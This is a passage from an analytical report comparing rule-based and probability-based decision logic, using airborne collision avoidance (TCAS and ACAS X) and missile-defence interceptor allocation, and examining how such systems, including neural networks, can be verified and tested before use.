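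This is a strong argument against requiring a person to approve every shot, but most proposals don't require that. The ICRC (2026) says it aims to ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. It lists missiles first among suitable targets and regards its recommended limits as consistent with current military practice. A supervised gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles could satisfy both the ICRC's limits and the US exception. The requirements that Bode and Watts propose are harder to reconcile with such a gun.

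The disagreement is sharper over systems that only partly resemble close-in defence. Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would target missiles, which are military by nature, but they would stand ready around the clock over much of the Earth. They would also have to fire while a missile's engine was still burning, when it might look much like a rocket carrying a civilian satellite. They would be hard to fit within the ICRC's limits on area and duration, and the US exception for local defence does not seem to cover them either.

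Attack drones are also incoming munitions, but some fly no faster than a light aircraft and take many minutes to arrive, so a crew facing one of these usually has time to identify it. If fifty arrive together, the crew may have only a few seconds for each, and the argument for automatic fire then depends on the number of drones.

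## Which approach decides better, against chance and against an opponent

Comparing TCAS with ACAS X is the nearest thing to a fair test of explicit rules against optimisation over probabilities. Both systems do the same job and choose from the same set of instructions to pilots, so engineers can run both on the same encounter and see which keeps the aircraft further apart. No similar comparison is public for a weapon's firing logic.

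Nobody in the test's encounters is trying to defeat the system. This is a large gap, because a method that decides better against chance may not decide better against an opponent.

### TCAS and ACAS X on the same encounters

Holland and colleagues ran TCAS and a 2013 version of ACAS X through identical simulated encounters, with the same sensor errors and the same model of how pilots respond. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. For every 1,000 that would happen with no system on board, there were 36 with TCAS and about 15 with ACAS X, a reduction of 59 per cent. These counts include those that each system caused. ACAS X also issued fewer alerts, by 59 per cent according to the paper's summary but 50 per cent according to one passage.

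Engineers had to correct the optimiser. The first of its nine versions reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to keep the aircraft apart. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, which in practice is a hand-written rule against reversing twice. The final version reversed about two-thirds less often than TCAS. All nine versions took fifteen months, while a small set of changes to TCAS had taken nearly six years. Much of optimisation's advantage here was that people could correct its mistakes quickly.

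Gains were smaller in later tests. *Adaptive Stress Testing* lists results that Lincoln Laboratory, which helped to develop ACAS X, produced for the FAA by 2018. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how EUROCONTROL staff tested a later version on nine million encounters generated from European radar data.

| Source | Encounters | Near collisions compared with TCAS |
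|---|---|---|
| Holland and colleagues | US model | 59% fewer |
| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | US model, 6 million encounters | 20% fewer |
| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | Larger set, 75 million encounters | 17% fewer |
| *Adaptive Stress Testing* | 100,000 encounters similar to Überlingen | 54% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL | European model, pilots follow the advice | 16–24% fewer |
| EUROCONTROL | European model, one pilot ignores the advice | Up to 47% fewer |

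The drop in alerts was more consistent, at 52 per cent in the 2018 results and about 60 per cent when EUROCONTROL replayed real European encounters.

### Why the gains range from 16 to 59 per cent

Pilot behaviour explains much of the spread. In EUROCONTROL's simulations where both aircraft had a system and both crews obeyed it, TCAS and ACAS X each left less than 0.2 per cent of the original near collisions, so there was hardly any risk left to remove. ACAS X improves most on TCAS when somebody does the unexpected, as at Überlingen, because its designers included unreliable pilots in the model. EUROCONTROL calls this a substantial benefit, given how many European crews do not follow their advisories properly.

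Percentages also don't show how many near collisions a system prevents. ACAS X prevented about 2,230 per 100,000 encounters in the Überlingen-like set and about four per 100,000 in the US set. Researchers deliberately fill both sets with dangerous encounters, so neither number describes ordinary flying.

The fall from 59 to 20 per cent is harder to explain, because both results used encounters from the same US model. The software had changed between the two tests, and other test assumptions may have changed too, but neither source separates the effects. The 2013 figure also came from the system's developers, who had tuned it on the same kinds of encounter, which would tend to make the new system look better.

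Better data explains some of the rest. EUROCONTROL's higher figure, 24 per cent, applies when the other aircraft broadcasts its satellite position, which ACAS X can use. Without the broadcast the gain is 16 per cent. The decision logic may not account for all of that 16 per cent, because ACAS X also estimates an aircraft's vertical speed more accurately from noisy measurements. Engineers could give a rule-based system the same estimation method, and it would probably improve too.

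The evidence favours optimisation, but its advantage is smaller than the headline figure from 2013. The gain in safety is modest when everyone behaves as expected and much larger when they don't. Optimisation also greatly reduced unnecessary alerts in every test.

### Where TCAS did better

EUROCONTROL looked for measures on which ACAS X was worse, and found some. Between 5,000 and 13,500 ft, when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system, TCAS was safer, with more than 99 per cent statistical confidence. The analysts traced the difference to vertical chases, in which both aircraft are climbing or both descending. ACAS X sometimes told one of them to level off on the far side of the other's altitude, and the manoeuvre brought them together. The effect was about a tenth of the size of ACAS X's overall benefit, so small that the team simulated 6.6 million encounters in this band to measure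 it.

ACAS X was also less likely than TCAS to give corrective advice when aircraft passed very close to each other. The European radar recordings contained 86 such encounters. TCAS gave no corrective advice in two of them, and ACAS X gave none in 13. ACAS X therefore failed a European acceptance criterion that required advice in at least 95 per cent of cases. Expert working groups accepted the result anyway, because the aircraft in these encounters were converging very slowly and the simulations showed no increase in collisions. EUROCONTROL still recommended warning crews about the missing alerts in training, since a pilot who sees another airliner go by without an alert may well conclude that the system has failed.

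Average results can miss rare failures, so *Adaptive Stress Testing* searched for them directly. Its program used reinforcement learning to steer simulated aircraft towards the most likely path to a near collision. From 2,700 starting situations, it searched for cases in which only one system failed, and found 28 for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. These counts are not accident rates, because the program deliberately searched for failures. The paper judges all 28 ACAS X cases to be very rare in practice.

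TCAS and ACAS X failed in different ways. In one case, TCAS gave its first advice just as the two aircraft were crossing in altitude and then reversed it, and because the pilots took time to respond, the aircraft crossed three times. Many of the ACAS X failures involved an aircraft that was turning while climbing or descending very fast. In some of these, TCAS had alerted both crews earlier and they avoided each other. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts by waiting for better information, but during a fast climb the wait can leave too little time to avoid the other aircraft.

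An air-defence system that waits for another radar update would be exposed in the same way. Waiting can be the better choice on average, as in the earlier firing example, but the system can still lose the ship if a missile flies faster than is likely under its model.

### No record from airline service yet

All these results come from simulation. According to undated FAA slides, the standard for the airliner version, ACAS Xa, took effect in February 2020, and the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS equipment in March 2022. It had not certified any ACAS Xa equipment when it prepared the slides. In October 2025 Katz and colleagues still described TCAS as the system that regulators require, and expected it to remain in use long after ACAS X arrives. A US bill summarised in the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) would make the FAA study whether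 ACAS Xa could keep giving alerts at lower altitudes.

Comparing two systems by their collision records in airline service would also take many decades. According to Katz and colleagues, jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year and have about one mid-air collision per 650 million hours, which is one every eight or nine years worldwide. Regulators will therefore have to rely on near misses, alert records and more simulation. There is even less data on air defences, which fire far less often than airliners fly.

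### Four interceptors and two missiles

A ship under attack faces a choice that TCAS never does, which is how to divide a limited number of interceptors among several missiles. Researchers call this weapon-target assignment. Each missile has a single-shot kill probability, p, the chance that one interceptor destroys it. If the shots succeed or fail independently, then:

chance of destroying a missile with x interceptors = 1 − (1 − p)^x

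The chance of destroying every missile is the product of these terms, and the defence looks for the division that makes the product largest.

Suppose two missiles are approaching and the ship has four interceptors. Each interceptor has a 0.7 probability of destroying missile A if fired at it, and 0.4 for missile B. If the ship fires all four at once, two at each missile, it destroys A with probability 0.91 and B with probability 0.64, so it destroys both with probability 0.58. This is the best way to fire all four at once. Firing one at A and three at B gives 0.55, and firing three at A and one at B gives 0.39.

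The ship could instead fire one interceptor at each missile, check the results, and then use the other two where needed. The first two shots have four possible results.

| After the first two shots | Probability | Next two shots | Chance they finish the job | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both destroyed | 0.28 | None needed | 1 | 0.28 |
| Only A destroyed | 0.42 | Two at B | 0.64 | 0.27 |
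| Only B destroyed | 0.12 | Two at A | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Neither destroyed | 0.18 | One at each | 0.28 | 0.05 |

The contributions add up to 0.71, so looking once raises the chance of survival from 58 to 71 per cent with the same four interceptors. More than a quarter of the time, it also leaves two of them unused. Looking after every shot would not raise the chance of survival further, because even when interceptors are fired in pairs, one can go to an already destroyed missile only if no other missile is left to shoot at.

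Looking takes time, and a later shot may be less likely to hit. In this example, looking is still worthwhile if the second pair of interceptors keeps at least two-thirds of its original kill probability. Against the 850 m/s missile discussed earlier, a ship with a ten-second reaction time has just enough time for a second shot. If a slow decision uses up that time, the ship has to fire everything at once and accept 0.58.

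The ship might also mistake a surviving missile for a destroyed one and stop firing at it. If it makes this mistake with 10 per cent of surviving missiles, its chance of destroying both missiles falls from 0.71 to 0.66. Firing all four at once becomes the better plan only when the error rate exceeds about 27 per cent.

### When spreading fire evenly is best

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), of the Naval Postgraduate School and the University of California, Berkeley, studied the general problem in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*. They modelled it as a Markov decision process whose state is the set of missiles still flying. In each round the defence fires a fixed number of interceptors, and only then learns which missiles it destroyed. They considered three aims: clearing the attack as quickly as possible, destroying every missile by a deadline, and wasting as few shots as possible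 on missiles that other shots have already destroyed.

Exact planning quickly becomes impractical as the number of missiles and interceptors grows, because a ship has only a moment to calculate its response. With ten missiles and twenty interceptors per round, there are about ten million ways to divide a single salvo among the missiles, and 1,024 combinations of missiles that might still be flying.

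The simplest policy is to spread the interceptors as evenly as possible over the surviving missiles, regardless of how hard each one is to hit. Chen and colleagues proved that this is the best possible policy for all three aims if all the missiles are equally hard to hit or if the defence fires no more than two interceptors per round. The example above meets the second condition, so no other plan that fires in pairs could beat 0.71.

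When the defence has three or more shots per round and some missiles are harder to destroy than others, spreading the shots evenly can be a mistake. In one example, three missiles have kill probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the defence has three rounds of three shots. The best opening is two shots at the hardest missile, one at the next hardest and none at the easiest, which a later shot will probably destroy. But concentrating on the hardest missile isn't always right. If one missile has a kill probability of 0.2, three others have 0.6 and there are only two rounds of three shots, the best opening fires no shots at the hardest one.

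When there is time for only one round of firing, ignoring how hard each missile is to destroy can greatly reduce the chance of destroying them all. Suppose a ship has twelve interceptors and faces three easy missiles, each with a kill probability of 0.95 per interceptor, and one hard missile with a kill probability of 0.1. Firing three interceptors at each missile gives a 27 per cent chance of destroying all four, while firing one at each easy missile and nine at the hard one gives 53 per cent.

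That plan depends on knowing which missile is the hard one. If the ship picks wrongly and sends nine interceptors at an easy missile, its chance of success falls to 9 per cent. Concentrating fire is better than spreading it only if the ship picks the hard missile at least 42 per cent of the time. A random guess among the four missiles would be right 25 per cent of the time, so the ship needs sensor information to reach that threshold. Chen and colleagues likewise recommend spreading interceptors evenly when the missiles' difficulties are unknown.

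### Greedy rules that use difficulty

A greedy policy does whatever helps most in the current round and ignores later ones. Chen and colleagues designed two such policies, one of which assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the missile where it adds most to the chance of clearing the whole attack in that round. In the example with missiles A and B, if the ship had to fire all four interceptors at once, the first two would go to different missiles, because the chance of clearing the attack is zero until each missile has an interceptor assigned to it. The third would go to B, raising the chance from 0.28 to 0.45, and the fourth to A, raising it to 0.58.

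To avoid wasted shots, the other greedy policy sends each interceptor to the missile most likely to have survived the interceptors already assigned to it. This favours hard-to-intercept missiles more strongly.

The researchers compared these policies with the exact optimum for two to seven missiles. On average, each greedy policy came within 1 per cent of the optimum for the aim it was designed for. Spreading interceptors evenly was never more than 15 per cent worse on average, and it did best when speed was the aim. It fell further behind as the missiles became more unequal and as the defence had more interceptors to distribute. Assigning every interceptor at random was consistently the worst policy.

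Those averages don't guarantee good results in every attack. Chen and colleagues proved that the greedy policy for avoiding waste always achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible number of useful shots. They also proved that the policy that tries to clear the attack can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best plan. This can happen when there are two rounds and the attack mixes many easy missiles with many extremely hard ones, because the policy fires second shots at easy missiles instead of starting early on the hard ones.

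The choice of objective also matters, because an optimiser that minimises wasted interceptors can leave the ship in danger for longer. If the ship fires four interceptors per round at two missiles, and each interceptor has a 0.3 chance of destroying one missile or a 0.6 chance of destroying the other, the policy that avoids waste sends three at the harder missile and one at the easier one. Sending two at each clears the attack sooner. The optimiser's designers would notice this only if they also measured time.

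These findings do not clearly favour either rules or probabilities. The best practical method is a procedure that an engineer could write on one page and a crew could learn, but it needs an estimated probability for each missile. Where those estimates are poor, an even simpler rule is safer.

The model assumes that the kill probabilities are correct, that the defence can tell accurately which missiles it has destroyed, and that every track really is a missile. It also assumes that shots fail independently. If whatever makes the first interceptor miss would also make the second miss, extra interceptors add little. In the extreme case, where all interceptors fired at a given missile succeed or fail together, the ship with four interceptors destroys both missiles only 28 per cent of the time, however it divides its interceptors between them.

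### What a learned allocator would have to beat

Some designers would rather train a neural network or ask a language model to divide the interceptors. The greedy policies would be hard for either to improve on. In the small simulated attacks, where the optimum is known, a perfect learned policy could improve on the better greedy policy by at most about 1 per cent on average. Beating random allocation would show very little, because spreading the interceptors evenly does that without any information about how hard each missile is to intercept.

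More computation helped little in these tests. Chen and colleagues also tried a published method that solves an optimisation problem in every round. The greedy policy was better at avoiding waste over two rounds and needed far less computing. The optimisation method did slightly better only in larger attacks of 10 to 30 missiles, when the defence had just one interceptor per missile in each round.

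Learning can help more where the model is too simple. On a real ship, some launchers can't reach some missiles, the missiles arrive at different times, interceptors take time to reach their targets, and the ship may run out of interceptors before the next attack. Nobody has a short procedure that handles all of this well, but a policy trained on millions of simulated raids might.

But such a policy learns everything from its simulator, including any mistakes in the kill probabilities. A convincing test would change those probabilities after training. It would also give the greedy policy the same sensor information as the network, so that gains from better data weren't counted as gains from better decisions, as they are in some of the ACAS X figures.

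A language model writes its answer piece by piece, which takes time, and it may assign interceptors that the ship doesn't have. Software can reject such an answer, but the ship then needs another allocation immediately. The obvious fallback is the greedy policy, which needs only a few comparisons per interceptor. If that policy is nearly as good as the best possible plan, there seems to be little reason not to use it from the start. Language models may be more useful before the fight, when planners have time to check their proposals.

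### Against chance, a fixed choice is enough

Random allocation did badly because acting at random cannot improve the expected result when the uncertainty comes only from chance and not from an opponent. A randomised policy's expected result is an average of the expected results of the actions it chooses among, and an average cannot be better than the best of them. Every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions therefore has an optimal policy that involves no randomness.

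Choosing targets at random makes the ship with four interceptors less likely to destroy both missiles. If it fires all four at once, its chance is 0.58 with two aimed at each missile, but 0.45 if it picks each interceptor's target by tossing a coin, partly because all four go to the same missile one time in eight.

### Against an opponent who learns

The comparison changes when an opponent can study the defence. Suppose a defender has one air-defence battery and two sites to protect, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. The attacker can strike one site. The attack fails if the battery is there; otherwise, the defender loses the site's value. The defender's losses are as follows:

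| | Attack on first site | Attack on second site |
|---|---|---|
| Battery at first site | 0 | 1 |
| Battery at second site | 3 | 0 |

If the battery is always at the more valuable site, the attacker learns this, strikes the other one, and the defender loses 1 every time. Now let the defender choose the site at random for each attack, putting the battery at the first site with probability p. An attack on the first site then costs 3 × (1 − p) on average, and an attack on the second costs p. The attacker will choose whichever is larger, so the defender does best by making them equal:

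3 × (1 − p) = p, which gives p = 0.75

The average loss is then 0.75 whichever site the attacker chooses, so the attacker gains nothing from knowing the exact probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss has a best strategy of this sort, although in some games it is a single fixed choice.

Randomising protects against an attacker who exploits a predictable defence, but it can increase the average loss against one who does not. If attacks fell on the two sites equally often regardless of the battery's position, always protecting the first site would lose only 0.5 on average, while the random policy would lose 0.75. Randomising is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise strike the unprotected site more than three-quarters of the time.

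The random policy also exposes the defender to a larger single loss. If the battery always guards the first site, the defender never loses more than 1. Under the random policy, an attack on the first site succeeds a quarter of the time, and the defender then loses 3. If the first site is a city and the second an airfield, a government might reasonably refuse that risk, even though the average loss is lower. The game would then be undervaluing the city, which would be worth far more than three airfields.

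The benefit also depends on secrecy. If the attacker can see where the battery is before choosing a target, the random policy loses 3 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Its average loss is then 1.5, which is worse than the loss of 1 from leaving the battery at the first site. A regular rota of three nights at one site and one at the other has the same weakness, because the attacker can work out where the battery will be. If the battery stops only 80 per cent of attacks, most of the advantage disappears even if its location is secret, because the best random policy loses 0.9 on average, against 1 for the fixed one.

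### Why identity is different

The argument for randomising therefore applies best to deployment decisions, such as where to put a battery, which route a patrol takes, or when a unit moves. Each option is acceptable in itself, and the enemy gains by correctly guessing the defender's choice.

Deciding whether a track is an enemy is mostly a decision against chance rather than against an opponent. An airliner's crew is not trying to defeat the ship, so the ship gains nothing by being unpredictable. In the earlier firing example, a track that was still inbound at the last chance carried an expected loss of 28 if the ship fired and 90 if it held fire. Firing 70 per cent of the time would give an expected loss of 46.6, which is worse than always firing. If the track had turned away, holding fire would carry no expected loss, and firing one time in ten would raise it to 10.

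An enemy might disguise a missile as a friendly aircraft, so the identity decision would also involve an opponent. Even then, firing at random on friendly-looking tracks is a poor response. Suppose that 1,000 such tracks include ten disguised missiles. If the ship fires at a random tenth of them, it will on average shoot at one missile and 99 friendly aircraft. Firing at a fifth doubles both numbers. The average ratio stays the same whatever share the ship fires at randomly, and only better evidence about which tracks are missiles can change it.

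Randomness can help in gathering the evidence. If a ship has time to check only some unidentified aircraft by radio or with a better radar, choosing some of them at random makes it harder for an enemy to predict which will go unchecked. This is less dangerous than deciding at random whether to fire, because an unnecessary check takes only a little time, while an unnecessary shot can kill everyone on board an aircraft.

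Most useful randomising can also happen well before the attack. A commander can randomly choose the battery's position a day ahead, and choose again if the result unintentionally leaves a city exposed. Rejecting too many results, however, would make the positions predictable. The machine that has seconds to decide whether to fire can then always respond the same way to the same evidence.

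## Which approach can be checked before it is used

Verifying a decision system before it is used can mean several things. An engineer may be able to read the logic and follow why it leads to a particular action. A mathematician may be able to prove that a property, such as "the system never advises a climb towards an aircraft just above", holds in every situation that a model allows. Or a team may run the system many times and estimate how often it fails. A system can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. People who favour explicit rules often argue that engineers can verify rules in advance but not stochastic methods, and whether they are right may depend on which check they mean.

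ACAS X uses probabilities but always gives the same advice for the same inputs, so engineers can check it like any other fixed program. A randomised policy, which chooses its actions partly by chance, is harder to test. If it picks a dangerous action once in 1,000 times in a given situation, 100 tests of that situation will miss the danger about 90 per cent of the time. An engineer who could read the stored probabilities would see the danger immediately. A proof of safety would have to cover every action the policy might choose.

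### Reading the logic

Few people could follow the full TCAS rules. According to Katz and colleagues, the published standard contains pseudocode, an outline that each manufacturer has to turn into working software. With ACAS X, manufacturers instead program lookups in a table that the standard supplies, and they can update the logic by loading a new table. They have fewer rules to mistranslate, although nobody can read the whole table.

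Neural networks are even harder to check. *Prophecy* (2025) describes a tool for extracting rules from a network that issues turn advisories for unmanned aircraft. Each rule links an advisory, such as "weak left", to the values of neurons in a middle layer. An engineer can then see which neuron values lead to the advisory, but still has to work out which positions of the two aircraft produce those values.

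### Checking the ACAS X table

No one can prove that ACAS X prevents every near-collision, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore asked only whether the table gives a safe advisory whenever one exists. They worked with the system's developers on a version for airliners.

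A simple model of an encounter defines the safe region for each advisory. In the model, the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed. The pilot who receives the advisory doesn't turn, and after a short delay accelerates up or down at a quarter of g or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The slowest permitted response traces a curve followed by a straight line. Each point on that path is the centre of a flat disc with a radius of 500 ft, extending 100 ft above and below the point. The other aircraft is in the safe region if it stays outside all these discs and on the correct side of the path.

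They wrote the boundaries of the safe regions as formulas. They then used KeYmaera, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, to prove that a pilot who follows an advisory from inside its safe region cannot have a near-collision, as long as both aircraft behave as the model assumes. A computer could then check each table entry with arithmetic, by putting the positions, speeds and advisory into the formula, without simulating what happened next.

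The computer did this for every combination of 187 directions of relative motion, 37 relative speeds, 101 distances, 25 vertical speeds for each aircraft, 45 height differences and 33 advisory states, about 649 billion points in all. With a three-second pilot delay, either the table's advice was safe or no advisory would have been safe at 97.7 per cent of the points. At the other 2.3 per cent, about 15 billion points, the advice was not proven safe under the model, although a safe alternative existed.

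Neither percentage is a failure rate, because aircraft rarely reach many of these points and the model assumes that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, although ACAS X would often correct that advisory a few seconds later. The 97.7 per cent also includes cases in which a collision was unavoidable.

Some of the counterexamples were still alarming. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 50 ft per second towards another that is 1,200 ft higher, 4,000 ft away and descending at the same rate. They close horizontally at 180 ft per second, so they pass each other after 22 seconds. If neither pilot changes course, they reach the same altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,020 ft apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advisory for the climbing pilot is not to climb. If the pilot follows it, the aircraft rises another 155 ft as it levels off, the other descends 1,110 ft, and they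 pass with about 67 ft between them. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began to improve.

The check covered only the grid points. Between them, ACAS X takes a weighted average of the neighbouring entries, which can produce advice that none of those entries would give alone. Suppose that climbing has a cost of 0 at one point and 1 at the next, descending has a cost of 1 and then 0, and staying level has a cost of 0.4 at both. Halfway between, climbing and descending each have a cost of 0.5, so ACAS X advises staying level, although that is the best choice at neither point. The check also left out the costs that ACAS X adds in flight, for example near the ground, and it assumed that the system has exact positions and speeds for both aircraft.

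Even with these gaps, the work shows that engineers can verify a system built on probabilities. The formulas do not depend on how the designers arrived at an advisory, so engineers could apply them equally well to advice from hand-written rules or a neural network. Proofs about rules also need assumptions. For example, an earlier analysis of TCAS assumed that two equipped aircraft would end up with opposite advisories.

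### If the other aircraft manoeuvres

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced the model's most restrictive assumption, that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. They used a game in which the other aircraft can change its vertical speed or, in one of their models, its direction. They proved that a pilot who receives a safe advisory always has a way to avoid a near-collision, whatever the other aircraft does within stated limits.

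For vertical manoeuvres, the strategy is to add the other aircraft's maximum acceleration to the pilot's usual acceleration. If, for illustration, the other aircraft can accelerate at 0.1 g, a pilot who would normally respond at 0.25 g responds at 0.35 g until their own aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed, then holds that speed and eases off after overshooting. The most realistic model also allows the system to change its advice later, but it assumes the other aircraft can manoeuvre only vertically.

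The theorem holds only if the pilot's aircraft is more manoeuvrable than the other and the pilot follows the strategy, so it guarantees nothing for a crew that does the opposite, as one crew did at Überlingen. Like the earlier proof, it assumes exact positions and speeds.

A ship can't outmanoeuvre a missile, so the theorem doesn't apply to missile defence. The general method could still help, because it doesn't require anyone to guess how likely each enemy move is. Engineers could also prove conditional properties of firing logic, such as "if the track has a valid IFF reply, the system holds fire", whether the logic is a rule set or a table. But such a proof can't show whether a track without a reply is hostile.

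### Proving properties of neural networks

Researchers usually test methods for verifying neural networks on the compressed version of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. It consists of 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. Each network takes five numbers that describe the encounter and scores five options, including a strong left turn and no advice.

Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is not ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the whole network reduces to simple linear formulas. But 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

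Verification programs calculate bounds on a network's output instead of checking every case. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, the other outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and the network outputs their sum. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so a quick bound puts the sum between 0 and 2. The sum never exceeds 1.5, but this bound is too loose to prove it. If the program splits the range of x at zero, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so the sum is at most 1 and the proof is complete. A real network may need a huge number of such splits.

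These programs have improved, as their annual competition shows. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 186 checks on the ACAS Xu networks. Some of these originally took days or never finished, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds for each. Larger networks remain difficult to check. The winning program could not answer 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers within 1,000 seconds each, including 14 per cent of the questions about one of them. A network that identified targets from images would probably be more like these classifiers than like ACAS Xu.

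The verifiers contain bugs. On the main set, the fourth-placed program solved 2,637 problems but also gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but the computer running the network rounds its numbers. Under the competition's earlier rules, one program could prove a property and another "disprove" it within the permitted tolerance, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened those rules in 2026, but a result very close to a boundary can still depend on the software that runs the network.

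One remedy is for the verifier to write out a proof that a simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tries to shorten such proofs. Its tests include ACAS Xu, but the proof-writing version of the verifier could handle only a few of the competition's problem sets.

Researchers can also estimate how likely a network is to break a property, instead of proving that it never does. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on this probability. On the ACAS Xu networks, its method gave narrower bounds than one other method, and a third ran out of time on every case. The probability depends on how often each input occurs, which somebody has to estimate.

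A proof also covers only the properties someone wrote down. The ACAS Xu checks use ten, and a network could satisfy all of them and still give worse advice than the original table in situations they don't cover. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, avoid this by comparing the network with the table at every grid point and storing the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the system checks these stored corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none.

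They built such systems for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal logic, which had about 2.2 million grid points, and the vertical logic, which had about 36.5 million. In the best designs, the networks were right at 97 per cent or more of the points, and the corrections handled the rest. The table for the horizontal logic took up nearly a thousand times as much space as the combined system, and the table for the vertical logic took up more than ten times as much.

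The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and the full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger. Like the other ways of compressing ACAS X, the approach needs an existing table to copy, and a perfect copy reproduces any mistakes in that table. Still, the approach replaces the vague question of whether a network has learned well with one that a computer can answer completely.

### Certification of learned components

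Regulators have accepted a standard for ACAS X, whose logic is a fixed table, but they are still working out what to require of neural networks. Christensen and colleagues describe the guidance as of August 2026. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published a concept paper, now in its second issue, that adds steps for training a model and verifying the learning process to the usual development sequence. Developers have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, quantify how well its performance will carry over to new data, and show that it behaves stably throughout those conditions, including rare cases. EASA does not consider statistical testing alone sufficient.

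A proposed third issue, still open for consultation at that time, extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general. The FAA has also published initial guidance, and a joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is preparing a standard, AS6983.

Aviation software is graded from A to E by how much harm a failure could do, with A the most serious. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have shown that some learned components, including one that recognises runway signs, are compatible with the ordinary process up to level C, but that the standard methods are not enough for levels A and B. This guidance does not govern weapons, but it gives an idea of how much evidence a cautious regulator wants before people's lives depend on a learned component.

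### Searching for the likeliest failures

Testing can proceed without any access to the logic. In adaptive stress testing, which produced the 28 ACAS X failures and 39 TCAS failures described earlier, the collision avoidance software runs inside a simulator as a sealed program. A reinforcement learning algorithm controls the chance events around it, such as when a pilot happens to turn or climb. It tries to maximise a score:

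score = sum of log(likelihood of each chance event) + bonus for a near-collision, or − miss distance if there is none

Adding the logarithms of the likelihoods ranks runs in the same order as multiplying the likelihoods, so among runs that end in a near-collision, the most likely one scores highest. The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a run in which the aircraft pass 600 ft apart scores higher than an equally likely one in which they pass 3,000 ft apart.

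*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that searches on a prototype of ACAS X found near-collisions in 18 of 100 runs with two aircraft and 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In others, the pilot manoeuvred against the advice before obeying it.

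The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in the coordination messages, which aircraft exchange in pairs. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two is supposed to stay level while they pass above and below it. In some searches all three received conflicting messages, stayed level and converged. The TCAS and ACAS X teams already knew about this problem and were working on it.

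These searches assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always responded after the same delay. When a search finds no failure, nobody can tell whether the system is safe in that encounter or the algorithm missed one.

### How many trials are enough

Finding failures is different from showing that they are rare. Suppose each trial has the same probability, p, of failure and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The limit is where

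(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a system fires wrongly at fewer than one in 10,000 friendly tracks, testers need about 30,000 representative friendly tracks and no wrong engagements. This number is 3 divided by the target error rate, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the system wrongly engages even one track, the number needed rises considerably.

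| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.7 billion |

Live trials can't supply such numbers. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. A system that passed all 279 could still fail in up to about one in 93 such encounters. The developers used the flights mainly to improve the system and check that the simulations were realistic.

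Simulation can reach the larger numbers, and testers need fewer runs if they simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a very fast climb, and the system fails in one in 100 of those and nowhere else. Ordinary sampling would then produce one failure per 100,000 runs on average. If half the simulated encounters involve fast climbs, testers see a failure about every 200 runs. They count each as 1/500 of a failure, because fast climbs are 500 times too common in the simulation. This gives the same estimate with far fewer runs, but only if testers know how common fast climbs really are.

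The trials must also be independent. If a team replays 300 scenarios 100 times each with slightly different radar noise, it has 30,000 runs but perhaps little more evidence than 300 runs would give. If engineers change the logic after a failure, the earlier successful runs are no longer direct evidence about the new version. These requirements apply to rules, tables and networks.

### Why wartime is hard to represent

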